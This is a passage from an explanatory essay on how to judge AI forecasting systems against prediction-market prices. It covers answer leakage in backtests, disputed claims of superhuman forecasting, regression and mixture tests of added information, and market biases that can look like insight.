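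A second AI can read the search results and remove any page that mentions later events, but it will miss some. In a backtest of AIA Forecaster, an AI system from 2025, its developers found leaks in 1.65% of the search results. At that rate, an AI that reads 20 results per question would see at least one leak on about 28% of questions, if the leaks are independent. Removing pages also changes the evidence. For example, the original version of an article may have pointed to the wrong outcome and misled people who were forecasting at the time. If the publisher later added the result, the filter removes the whole article, and the AI being tested never has to deal with the misleading version.

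### Questions that reveal their own answers

Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions can leak answers even when the model and the search do not. In their example, someone asks in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If a backtest run in 2025 includes this among its resolved questions, the answer must be no, because a yes was not yet possible.

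The same trick works for events that happen early. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues published a well-known set of test questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could resolve by January 2024 only if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the set and at least 10% of another set, PROPHET. If an AI exploits the flaw on 4% of questions, each priced at 50 cents, its average Brier score improves by 0.01.

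Questions written after the event are worse. Some researchers have an AI turn old news stories into forecasting questions, but newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the questions can hint at their answers. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple programs got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the same collection right by picking up on such hints.

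### The superhuman forecaster of 2024

In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the bot used GPT-4o to search for news, list the reasons for and against an event, weigh them and settle on a probability. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot's accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the Metaculus crowd's was 87.0%. The Center argued that since crowds are mostly superhuman, a bot that equals a crowd must be superhuman too. It was therefore claiming that the bot matched the crowd, and the bot's lead of 0.7 points was well within the margin of error.

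Objections came within days. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that carried a copy of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, searched for one of the bot's own example questions, whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. With the date filter set to October 2023, the top result was an article that Google dated to August 2022 but that contained updates from April 19, 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code did check when pages were last updated, but doubted that the check was reliable.

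FutureSearch, which would lose business if such a simple bot worked, raised another problem in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. The bot beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment to its probabilities, which improved its Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The crowd scored 0.0952 without an adjustment, and a fair test would have adjusted both.

The most damaging reply came from Halawi, who ran the bot's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141, which put the bot about halfway between the crowd and someone who always answers 50%. Halawi also noted that GPT-4o knew Mike Johnson had become speaker of the House in late October 2023, the subject of one of the Metaculus questions.

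This retest was informal, and its questions were harder for the crowd as well, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. It removed most leaks from the training data, but not those from search, because it used the same search method. The bot still fell from slightly ahead of the crowd to far behind it. Nobody has measured how much of the original result came from leakage. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that such flaws inflated the published claims, but the burden of proof was on the people who called the bot superhuman.

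A Metaculus representative invited them to enter the bot in the site's live contests and offered to pay for running it. The best bots have since nearly caught up with the Pros in those contests, where leakage is impossible.

### Prices and forecasts from different days

Even a backtest with no leaks can overstate the AI's performance if it compares the AI's forecasts with an old market price. In 2024, Elvis Hsieh and two colleagues claimed that a system they had tested on Manifold questions could forecast at a human level. According to FutureSearch, they compared prices from April 15 with AI forecasts from an unspecified later date, and relied on Google's date filter to keep the AI from seeing news published in between.

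An AI can seem to beat a market when its forecast is compared with an older price, because the AI has seen more news. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents on April 15. On April 20, news raises the event's true chance to 80%, and the price rises to 80 cents. An AI that runs on April 22 finds the news and answers 75%. Its expected Brier score is 0.1625, which is much better than the April 15 price's 0.25 but slightly worse than the April 22 price's 0.16.

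A price that is too recent favors the market instead. In Douven's test, the closing price had a Brier score of 0.098 and the average of the 15 models had 0.266. The closing price reflects news up to the last minute, while the models had no search and knew nothing after their cutoffs. Douven therefore compared the models with the price on each one's cutoff date, and their scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as bad as the market's. But 0.266 is worse than answering 50% every time, so the result is weak evidence about an AI that can read the news.

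Matching the dates may not be enough in a market with little trading. If the last trade was on Friday, Tuesday's recorded price doesn't reflect news from the weekend. The midpoint between offers to buy and offers to sell is safer if those offers are recent.

### TimeSeek

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) is the most detailed recent backtest against prices. It used 150 Kalshi contracts that finished between October 2025 and January 2026. Ten models forecast each contract at five points in its life, from just after opening to just before closing, once with web search and once without. The models couldn't see the price, and the score compared each forecast with the price at the same moment.

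The results use a skill score, which is 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by the price's. Zero is a tie, 0.3 means that the model's Brier score was 30% lower, and −1 means that it was twice as high. With search, four of the ten models scored as follows:

| Model | Price 40 to 60 cents | Price under 10 or over 90 cents | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.301 | −0.692 | −0.068 |
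| GPT-5.2 | +0.217 | −1.069 | −0.252 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.047 | −0.829 | −0.312 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.123 | −1.502 | −0.615 |

All ten models were behind the price overall. Seven beat it when it was between 40 and 60 cents, but all ten did much worse when traders were nearly certain. Four beat the price just after a market opened, and none did just before it closed. Averaging Claude's forecasts with those of Kimi-k2.5, the best pairing, brought the overall score to −0.041, still short of the price.

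The models' failure at the extremes was more than excess caution. If events priced at 5 cents happen 5% of the time, a model would have to answer 23% to get a skill score of about −0.7 on them.

Claude's success near 50 cents looks too good. The price's Brier score there must be about 0.25, so Claude's skill score of 0.301 means a gain of roughly 0.075. To gain that much without leaked answers, Claude would have to disagree with the price by an average of 27 points and be right. Thin trading is one likely reason for the large gain. Half the contracts had less than about $35,000 in total trading, and the first forecast in a typical market came less than a day after the market opened. There were also only 129 forecasts in this price range, some of them repeats on the same contract, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

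Leakage could also have helped the models. The search relied on date filters, and two of the models date from 2026, after many of the contracts had finished. But leaks can't have been widespread, because a model that regularly found the answers would have beaten the price near closing too, and every model lost badly there. GPT-5.2 also beat the opening price by more without search than with it. TimeSeek is therefore reasonable evidence that AI can improve on a new, uncertain and lightly traded market, but it doesn't show that AI can beat a busy one.

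### Two backtests that say less about the price

In a September 2026 study, Li, Li and Cong used twenty times as many questions as TimeSeek and asked six models for a probability on each, with no search and no context. On about 1,500 questions from after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. A forecaster who gave every question a probability equal to the overall share that resolved yes would have scored about 0.216, so the models got some information from the questions. Li, Li and Cong did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so we don't know which would have been more accurate.

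The study treats all these questions as coming after the Claude models' cutoffs, but its own list of cutoffs contradicts this, since three of the four models have cutoffs between July 2025 and January 2026. Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of March 2025, is the only one for which every question came after the cutoff, and it had the best score of the four. Leakage therefore doesn't seem to have helped the others much, but a comparison between models can't rule it out.

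In July 2026, the Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024 with those of the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment's summary, the newspaper controlled for training cutoffs and found that the AI "at least does not perform worse" than the market. But the AI's explanations cited two market sources, the CME FedWatch tool and Polymarket, as its starting points, so it may have matched the market only by copying it. The Financial Times concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

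The test also covered only about 14 decisions, because the Federal Reserve schedules eight a year, and most of them were easy to predict by the final week. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters' probability of a cut was 100%, the market's was in the low 90s and the AI's was for a time below 90%. The superforecasters scored best, but one cut can't show that 100% was a better forecast than 92%. Their longer record is more impressive, though it covers only 16 decisions. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, an earlier Financial Times article found them 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2024 and 2025.

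### What makes a backtest credible

The safest questions were asked before the event and have a deadline that has passed. After the deadline, a question would have resolved whatever the answer was, so the fact that it has resolved doesn't reveal the answer. The questions should also have resolved after the model's release, because a model can't have trained on text from after that date. Requiring a gap of a few months after the published training cutoff is a weaker substitute. Either rule leaves few questions for the newest models, which people most want to test.

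For search, Paleka and colleagues suggest using an archive of pages saved at the time, which excludes later edits. Ranking the pages by simple word matching, or with an older model, keeps out hindsight but gives worse results. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting the AI's explanation into separate claims, checking when each became known, and building the forecast only from those known by the forecast date. This is stricter than reading the explanation for signs of leaked knowledge, but it could still fail if the outcome was in the training data of the model that weighs the claims.

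Researchers who must use older questions can estimate the leakage with a second model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose an AI has a Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the older model scores 0.18 and 0.22 on the same two sets. If the later questions were 0.04 harder for both models, the remaining 0.02 of the AI's gap is leakage, and its corrected score on the early questions is 0.16. Zhang and Stadie confirmed that the method works on models in which they had planted leaks. The older model must be good enough to lose accuracy as its knowledge ages, because a weak one makes the leakage look too large.

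In five current models that had scored better before the cutoff than after it, they found no significant leakage around the cutoffs they tested. This is fairly reassuring, but such a test can miss a leak too small for its sample to detect, and a leak of 0.01 would be enough to look like a good edge over the price. A developer who finds an edge of that size in a backtest should freeze the system, run it on new questions, and record the price at the moment of each forecast.

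## Tests of whether an AI adds information to the price

A developer who has recorded the price beside every forecast can test whether the AI adds information to the price, as well as which of the two is more accurate. An AI can be less accurate than the price and still use information that traders have missed. Data Golf, a golf statistics site, gives the example of a bookmaker who sets odds using only golfers' long-term form, which gets 95% of the way to the true probabilities. The other 5% depends on how each golfer has played at that course. One bettor has a slightly worse version of the bookmaker's form model, and another looks only at past results on the course. The form bettor's forecasts are much more accurate but add nothing to the odds. Only the course bettor can make money against this bookmaker, because those forecasts, though poor, contain information that the odds leave out.

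To test whether an AI adds information to the price, researchers fit a formula that predicts outcomes from the price and the AI's forecast together. They then check whether the formula predicts outcomes more accurately than the price alone on questions they did not use to fit it.

### Fitting the price and the forecast together

The usual formula works with log odds. A probability p has log odds L(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. For a price q and an AI forecast f, the formula is

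L(combined probability) = a + b·L(q) + c·L(f).

A regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit a set of known outcomes:

- The constant a shifts every forecast toward yes or no. A negative value would correct a market whose traders buy too many Yes contracts.
- The coefficient b is the weight on the price. If the AI adds nothing, a b of 1 (with a at zero) means that prices are right on average, and a b above 1 means that they are too close to 50%, as under the favorite-longshot bias.
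- The coefficient c measures what the AI adds for someone who already has the price. At zero it adds nothing. At 0.3, doubling the AI's odds raises the combined odds by 23%. A negative c means that the best forecast moves away from the AI's.

If a = 0, b = 0.8 and c = 0.3, a price of 50% and an AI forecast of 70% give a combined forecast of 56%. If the price and the AI's forecast are both 20%, the combined forecast is lower, at 18%, because b and c add up to more than 1. That makes sense if traders and the AI reached 20% from different evidence.

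For the overconfident AI described earlier, c would be about 0.18, and the formula would correct its answers of 90% and 10% to the 60% and 40% they should have been.

Adding a variable to a regression always improves the fit to old data at least slightly, even if the variable is random numbers. Researchers therefore need to fix the coefficients and score the formula on later questions. They should also hide the price from the AI. If the AI nearly copies the price, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench, the regression can't separate the AI's contribution from the price's, and the estimate of c becomes very imprecise.

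Many studies use a simpler mixture, q + w(f − q), where w is the AI's weight. As Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) show in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, the weight that gives the best Brier score is

w* = E[(f − q)(X − q)] / E[(f − q)²],

where X is the outcome (1 or 0) and E is the average over questions. The weight is positive if outcomes tend to fall on the AI's side of the price. The mixture then beats the price by w*² × E[(f − q)²]. By the same algebra, the AI's own Brier score minus the price's is (1 − 2w*) × E[(f − q)²]. So the AI is more accurate than the price only if its best weight is above one half, but it adds something whenever that weight is not zero. An AI with a best weight of 0.3 would lose to the price in a contest and still be worth consulting.

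### Benter's racing model

Bill Benter, a professional gambler in Hong Kong, described the best-known use of this method in 1994. His paper, *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 2008, in a reprint), sets out a model with two stages. The first stage estimates each horse's chance from facts such as its past performances, without using the odds. The second stage combines that estimate, fᵢ for horse i, with the probability qᵢ implied by the public's bets:

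pᵢ = fᵢ^α qᵢ^β / Σⱼ fⱼ^α qⱼ^β,

where the sum covers all the horses in the race. In a race with two horses, this is the log-odds formula with α for c, β for b and no constant. Benter kept the stages separate partly because the odds predict results so well that, in a single regression, they can hide the value of everything else.

Benter scored forecasts with a version of R² that is 0 for a forecaster who gives every horse in a race the same chance and 1 for one who always gives the winner a 100% chance. On 2,313 races, the odds alone scored 0.1237. A model using nine facts about the horses and a tally of the picks of about 48 newspaper tipsters both did worse, with nearly equal scores of 0.1016 and 0.1014.

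Combining the model with the odds raised the score from 0.1237 to 0.1327. Combining the tipsters' picks with the odds raised it only to 0.1239, because the public's bets already reflected nearly everything useful in those picks. On another set of races, a different version of the model raised the score from 0.1218 to 0.1396.

Small gains like these can still make betting profitable because a bettor can skip any horse. In a 12-horse race, a gain of 0.009 means that the combined forecast typically gave the winner about 2% more probability than the odds did, such as 10.2% instead of 10%. The track's cut is far larger. If the track keeps 18% of the pool, a horse with a 10% chance according to the odds is a good bet only when its true chance is above 12.2%. Most horses don't come close to that margin, but a bettor can use the combined forecast to wait for the few that exceed it. Benter reported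 significant positive results from five years of real betting.

The second stage also shows which bets to avoid. When a model's forecast differs from the odds, the true probability is usually between the two, so a bettor who relies on the model alone will make too many bets. In one of Data Golf's examples, the odds imply that a golfer has a 37% chance, while the course model puts it above 70%. If past results support a mixture of 95% odds and 5% course model, the combined forecast is 39%. The bookmaker's margin raises the price to 40%, so the bet isn't worth making, even though the course model alone implies a large profit.

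### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on a system built at Bridgewater, an investment firm. Several AI agents research each question separately, and a supervising agent runs more searches to settle their disagreements. A final adjustment moves the forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to be too cautious.

The test used 322 contracts on politics, economics and technology that finished in April and May 2025. The system forecast each one on five dates, which gave 1,610 questions. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the price's 0.111, though the gap might be partly luck (p = 0.057). The best mixture gave the system a weight of 0.33 and the price 0.67, and scored 0.106, better than either alone.

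These figures imply, by the formula above, that the AI's forecast and the price typically differed by about 20 percentage points, and that the best response was to move the price about a third of the way toward the forecast. An improvement of 0.005 is substantial, as large as the gain from correcting Polymarket's prices near 60 cents. But the study gives no confidence interval for the improvement, and the earlier sample-size formula suggests that detecting it reliably would take about 550 independent questions, while the test had only 322 contracts.

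The weights also had to be zero or more and add up to 1, so the test could not show that the AI made the price worse. If an AI's disagreements with the price usually point the wrong way, its best weight is negative, but this method gives it zero, the same as an AI that adds nothing. The method is also biased in the AI's favor, because a useless AI would get a positive weight by luck about half the time but could never get a negative one.

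The 95% interval for the AIA Forecaster's weight, 0.12 to 0.47, excludes zero, which is better evidence than the weight alone. But the interval is too narrow if the calculation treated five forecasts on one contract as independent. The combined score has a similar weakness. Alur and colleagues left out one forecast at a time when they fitted the weights, so the fitting data still included the other four forecasts on the same contract. With so few weights to fit, this probably made little difference. Leaked answers are a bigger concern in a backtest. In the study, removing suspected leaks hardly changed the score, but that check used ForecastBench questions, not these contracts.

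The markets may also have been easier to improve on than the study suggests by describing them as "liquid". A contract qualified as liquid if people had traded 5,000 units of it, which could be worth less than $5,000.

On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the weights were reversed, with 0.87 for the AI and 0.14 for the price. The AI had seen the price on those questions, and its score was 0.075 with the price and 0.085 without it. Alur and colleagues conclude that the price added nothing to the AI's forecasts there, but it appeared to add nothing because the forecasts already contained it.

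### When language models improve on a price

Three studies from 2026 ran similar tests with different models and markets. Tiwari and colleagues combined the forecasts of four open models with prices, crowd forecasts and statistical forecasts from nine sources. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Future Language*, used Kalshi contracts on whether a company would say a particular word in its next earnings call. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, tested four newer models on Kalshi and Polymarket contracts that were still open when they collected the evidence in September 2026. The table gives Brier scores:

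| Study | Questions | Price or outside forecast | AI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues | 1,610 | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 4,974 | 0.0757 | 0.0946 | 0.0732 |
| Kim and colleagues | 856 | 0.1402 | 0.1470 | 0.1392 |
| Tao and colleagues | 144 | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.179 |

The AI is less accurate than the price in every row, and in three of the four the combination is the most accurate.

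Tiwari and colleagues have the strongest evidence for a gain. Their models couldn't search and didn't see the outside forecast, and the best of them was 25% less accurate than that forecast. Combining the models' forecasts with the outside forecast still improved on it by 3.35%, with an interval from 1.80% to 4.90%. They allowed negative weights and fitted all weights only on questions that had already resolved. They also compared the result with a recalibrated outside forecast, so correcting a general bias in the prices can't explain the whole gain.

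The gain varied widely by source. It was 0.0037 on Manifold and 0.0048 on the crowd-forecasting site INFER, but only 0.0004 on 1,904 Polymarket questions, where the interval included zero. Within sources, the models' combined weight fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The natural explanation is that larger crowds have already found the information a language model has, although questions with more participants may also differ in other ways.

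Showing the models the outside forecast cut the value they added by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. That supports hiding the price from an AI even if its owner plans to combine the AI's forecast with the price.

Tiwari and colleagues also set aside 1,173 later questions as a final check. The gain on these was 0.0023, nearly the same as before, but the interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049. Because the interval includes zero, the check is consistent with the main result but doesn't confirm it. The models were also forecasting past events. A gap of at least 31 days after their training cutoffs reduces the risk of leaked answers but doesn't remove it.

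The evidence from Kim and colleagues, one of whom works at Kalshi, is much weaker. When they gave GPT-5.1 the price along with news and the company's last earnings call, it scored 0.1674. Telling it to start from the price and revise it only for good reason improved the score to 0.1470, still worse than the price itself. A mixture of 70% price and 30% model forecast beat the price by 0.001. Detecting a gain that small would take roughly 3,500 independent questions, and the study's 856 contracts came from only 70 earnings calls.

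The model may help most when the market is unsure. Of the 38 contracts priced between 50% and 70% where the model and the price favored different outcomes, the model was right on 22, but coin flips would do at least that well about one time in five.

Tao and colleagues found no gain. They collected search results while the questions were open, which rules out leaks from later pages, and gave them to models released before the questions opened. Even a mixture with only 20% weight on the models scored slightly worse than the price. The mixtures' scores imply that the best weight on the models just before the events was about −0.13, which Alur and colleagues' method would report as zero. With 144 questions, though, the standard error is roughly 0.2, so the models may have added nothing rather than made the forecasts worse.

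Their analysis of the errors explains why the models added so little. On average, the models were as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. An AI judge examined the largest gaps between the models and the market, and attributed nearly three times as much of them to public information the models never saw as to information they misread. In one case, the market gave a 99% chance that an album would sell more than 50,000 units in its first week. Every search service returned projections of 46,000 or less, and the album sold 61,000. Traders evidently had a source that the search services had not indexed.

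This may be due more to the search than to the models. All the models read the same search results, whereas the AIA Forecaster's agents chose their own searches and followed up on what they found. So the ForecastGym result doesn't contradict the AIA result, and a better search might have found information that the price lacked. But the most favorable results come from tests on past events, and the study with the best protection against leaks found no evidence that AI added information to the price.

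### Whether later prices move toward the forecast

A researcher can also check whether the price later moves toward the AI's forecast. In an efficient market, nobody can predict the next price change, because any known reason for the price to rise would have raised it already. If prices tend to rise after the AI gives a higher probability than the market and fall after it gives a lower one, the AI had information before the price reflected it. Sports bettors do the same when they compare the odds they took with the closing odds, the last ones before the game.

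The test compares the price when the AI makes its forecast with the price later, say after a week. A move toward the forecast counts as positive and a move away as negative. If the average move is 3 cents toward the forecast, with a standard deviation of 10 cents, about 70 independent questions give 80% power at the 5% threshold. Testing the same 3-cent edge on outcomes takes about 1,700 questions, because a 50-cent contract ends at either 0 or 100 cents, a standard deviation of 50. The outcome reflects every surprise up to the end of the contract, while the later price reflects only a week's worth. Using the later price also means the researcher doesn't have to wait for the event, which helps with questions that take years to resolve.

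The figure of 70 assumes that the price moves all the way to the AI's estimate by the second reading. If it moves only halfway, the test needs about 275 questions. If traders learn nothing before the outcome, the price won't move and the test will miss a real edge. An AI can also pass with a wrong estimate. If it relies on a faulty poll that traders see a few days later, the price will move toward its mistake. Price movement is therefore an early sign of an edge, but outcomes still have to confirm it.

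Testing whether an AI adds information to the price is easy to confuse with scoring how close it comes to the current price. Alur and colleagues did the second with 1,750 open markets, treating closeness as a sign of quality. The AIA Forecaster's average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. That is reasonable evidence that search helps, but a forecaster who copied the price would get a perfect zero. Recording the prices again a week later could have shown whether the AI's forecasts were ahead of the market.

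*ForecastGym* comes closer to testing whether a model adds information to the price. Tao and colleagues simulated buying whichever side a model favored when it disagreed with the price by more than five points, then selling at the next reading, usually two days later. All four models lost between 11 and 14 cents per dollar, which they attribute to prices tending to move away from the models' forecasts.

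Trading costs could account for most of those losses. On a 50-cent contract with a 2-cent spread, buying and selling under the simulation's fee rules costs about 11% of the stake, even if the price never moves. Holding to the end avoids the second trade and costs about 5%, and the models that held lost 4 to 6 cents per dollar. The results therefore look much like those of forecasts with no predictive value, but they don't rule out a small edge, because the intervals for the quick sales were about 20 cents wide. Contracts that finish within two weeks can move far more than 10 cents in two days. If the standard deviation is 20 cents rather than 10, the test needs about 275 questions instead of 70. A cleaner test would measure the change in the midpoint, before trading costs.

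Using the midpoint also reduces the problem of stale prices, which can spoil both this test and backtests. If the last trade came before a piece of good news and the AI forecasts after it, the price of the next trade will seem to move toward the AI's forecast, even though sellers had withdrawn their old offers before the AI made it.

Trade prices can make an AI appear to have an edge even in a market with no news. Suppose the midpoint stays at 40 cents, while trades take place at 38 or 42 depending on whether a seller or a buyer was in a hurry. An AI that always answers 40% will disagree with every recorded trade. After a trade at 38, the next is equally likely to be at 38 or 42, so the price rises by an average of 2 cents, toward the AI's forecast. After a trade at 42, it falls by an average of 2 cents, again toward the forecast. An AI with no information would therefore produce two thirds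 of the 3-cent move in the example above. Using midpoints avoids this problem, but recording the price at which somebody could have bought at the time of the forecast is safer still.

The AI's own trades can also move the price. If it buys at 40 cents in a thin market and uses up the cheapest offers, the next price may be 43. The AI's purchase caused that rise, so it isn't evidence that other traders independently agreed with the forecast. Other traders may then copy a purchase they think is well informed, or follow a forecast the developer has published. To avoid these effects, the developer can keep the forecasts private until after the second price reading, trade on only a randomly chosen half of the questions, and measure price moves on the other half.

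## Telling insight from a known market bias

An AI can beat a market price without knowing anything about the events it forecasts. Suppose contracts priced at 10 cents pay off 8% of the time. Forecasting 8% for all of them gives an expected Brier score of 0.08 × 0.92, or 0.0736, compared with 0.0740 for the price. Buying No costs 90 cents and returns 92 cents on average, so this trade also earns 2 cents per contract before trading costs.

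The rule takes no account of what a contract is about, yet with enough questions it would pass most of the tests described so far. By the earlier formula, it would take about 4,500 independent contracts to demonstrate its better Brier score with 80% power, and about 1,100 to demonstrate its betting profit. In the mixture test, the best weight is 1 on the rule and 0 on the price.

### Recalibrating the price

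The remedy is to correct the price for known biases before comparing the AI with it. A researcher takes contracts that settled before the test began, fits the relation between their prices and their outcomes, and applies it to every price in the test. The usual formula is the log-odds regression from the combination test without the AI's forecast:

L(r) = a + b·L(q),

where q is the price and r is the recalibrated price. The AI then has to score better than r.

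In the example, L(0.10) is −2.197 and L(0.08) is −2.442. With a = 0, the earlier data give b = 1.11, which turns a price of 10 cents into a probability of 8%. The recalibrated price scores 0.0736, the same as the rule, so the rule no longer has an advantage.

To fit both a and b, the researcher needs contracts from the whole range of prices. At 10 cents, b = 1.11 with a = 0 gives 8%, and so does b = 1 with a = −0.245. At 90 cents, the first pair gives 92% and the second gives 88%.

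The correction also has to vary with the subject and the time left. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted this formula to 58.7 million Kalshi trades at prices between 5 and 95 cents. The table uses Le's slopes, without the constants, to recalibrate a price of 70 cents:

| Category | Last hour | Two days to a week left | More than a month left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
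| Sports | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Crypto | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 71% | 69% |

If the political slope held in new data, a program that changed a price of 70 cents to a forecast of 83% a few days before the outcome would beat the price by about 0.016 per question. That is a larger advantage than most AI developers could hope for, and the program would need no knowledge of politics. A single curve for all of Kalshi would miss most of this error, because two thirds of the trades are on sports, where prices are close to right in the last week before the outcome.

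For contracts that settle far in the future, part of the pricing error comes from traders having to wait for their money. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) corrects for this by dividing the price by a discount factor estimated from nearly certain contracts with the same wait. For example, if nearly certain contracts due in a year cost 96 cents, a price of 72 cents becomes 75%.

Recalibration often improves a price only slightly. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The answer was yes 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied. A correction fitted on markets that settled before 2025 improved the Brier score of later markets from 0.141 to 0.139, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

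The gain was small because the correction treats everyone at the same price alike. If two people's goals both trade at 60 cents, both get the same recalibrated price, even if one person will succeed and the other will fail. Chen and colleagues tried adding each person's record on earlier goals, but even that did not improve on the price. Much of the missing information was private. People's own trades accounted for 38% of the price movement toward the outcome in markets about themselves, while creators' trades accounted for 9% in markets about outside events. An AI that beat these prices by 0.02 would almost certainly have learned something about the people involved.

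The 10-cent example shows how to separate the two sources of an edge. Suppose an AI correctly gives half of these contracts 11% and the other half 5%. Its Brier score is 0.0727, which is 0.0013 better than the price. Anybody could gain 0.0004 of that by answering 8% every time. The other 0.0009 comes from telling the contracts apart. When the forecasts are correct, the first part is the square of the average correction and the second is the variance of the forecasts. Demonstrating the 0.0009 takes about 2,000 independent contracts, roughly twice as many as showing that the AI beats the uncorrected price, so a developer can get an impressive result sooner by skipping the comparison with a constant 8% forecast.

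### Other rules that need no insight

Always betting on No is the simplest rule. Edelstein (2026) reports on the website InGame that Yes accounts for about 61% of traders' purchases in Kalshi markets about a specific person or company, but wins about 32% of the time. That gap doesn't prove that Yes is too expensive, since a buyer who pays 25 cents breaks even by winning one time in four.

The study behind those figures, by Bartlett and Maureen O'Hara, also measured profits. Makers, the traders who post offers, won on 63.4% of contracts in these markets. They gained 16.34 cents per winning contract and lost 23.13 cents per losing one, for an average profit of 1.91 cents per contract. Bartlett and O'Hara point out that a maker can earn this without forecasting any single outcome better than the market.

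| Rule | Exchange | Average return | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy No at 1 cent | Kalshi | +23% | Becker |
| Post offers in markets about one person or company | Kalshi | +1.91 cents per contract | Bartlett |
| Post offers in markets about the economy or asset prices | Kalshi | +0.82 cents per contract | Bartlett |
| Buy anything above 50 cents | Kalshi | Small gain | Bürgi and colleagues |
| Buy at 90 cents or more | Polymarket | +0.28% with contracts equal, +0.83% per dollar | Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe |
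| Buy No on unlikely temperatures, 30 to 48 hours ahead | Polymarket | −0.13% before fees, −0.23% after | Qiu and Qiu |

Most of these returns are small, and fees and spreads could erase several of them. But an AI that reports a 1% profit from buying favorites has done no better than a simple rule to buy favorites.

Another rule is to treat the price on the busier exchange as correct and trade on the quieter one. If a contract costs 50 cents on the busy exchange and 45 on the quiet one, and the busy exchange's price is right, buying on the quiet exchange earns 5 cents on average before trading costs. None of the studies in the table reports a return for this rule. To control for it, a researcher can add the busy exchange's price to the recalibration formula.

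A rule without insight can also appear to predict price movements. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe tracked longshot purchases by buyers who had posted offers. Valued at later trading prices, the purchases were up 4.9% after five minutes, 7.0% after an hour and 6.6% after a day. At settlement they had lost 36.3%. Some of the early gain probably reflects the spread, because these buyers paid the lower of the two quoted prices, while later trades took place at both. An AI that posted low offers for longshots would appear to predict price movements, but by settlement it would have lost more than a third of its money.

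### How a correction can pass for information

The mixture q + w(f − q) can move the market price q only toward or away from the AI's forecast f. If prices are generally too close to 50% and the AI's forecasts are more extreme, the AI can get a positive weight w just by moving prices away from 50%. The researcher may then conclude that the AI has found information the traders missed.

Pushing a cautious model's forecasts away from 50%, which is a routine step, makes this more likely. The AIA Forecaster does it by multiplying the log odds by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81% and 30% into 19%. In tests on ForecastBench questions, this improved the Brier score of its averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076.

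By coincidence, 1.73 is also Le's slope for Kalshi's political contracts with more than a month left. If an AI read the same news as the traders, reached the same 70%, and then had this step applied to its forecast, it would answer 81%, exactly the recalibrated price. The mixture test would then give the AI all the weight. Its developers might never notice the overlap, since they added the step to correct the model's underconfidence, not the market's.

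Alur and colleagues sensibly took the multiplier from earlier theoretical work instead of fitting it to their own benchmark. They accept that a fair comparison arguably requires applying the same kind of correction to the human forecasts. When they did this for the superforecasters, the best multiplier was 1.72, and the AI still scored better.

The combination test, however, used the uncorrected market price, so some of the mixture's improvement of 0.005 could come from correcting the market's bias. The AI couldn't copy the prices because it couldn't see them, but forecasts based on the same public evidence would often be close to them. One could check this by recalibrating the price on contracts that settled before the test period and then refitting the weights.

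The small gain that Kim and colleagues found in earnings-call markets has a similar weakness, because Kalshi traders tend to overpay for Yes in markets about a single company. If Yes were overpriced by about three points throughout, correcting that alone would produce the entire reported gain of 0.001. Whether the gain came from this correction depends on how far the model's answers leaned toward No. Tiwari and colleagues did compare their mixture with a recalibrated forecast, which makes their result more convincing.

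The full log-odds regression is safer than the mixture because it can correct the price without using the AI's answers. If those answers are only a recalibrated price, they add nothing to the regression. But with a constant of zero, the logistic formula always makes its largest corrections near 20 and 80 cents. Polymarket's largest errors were near 60 cents, so an AI that had picked up that pattern could still be credited with new information. A more flexible curve would correct for the pattern, given enough data to fit it.

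### When the recalibrated price is wrong

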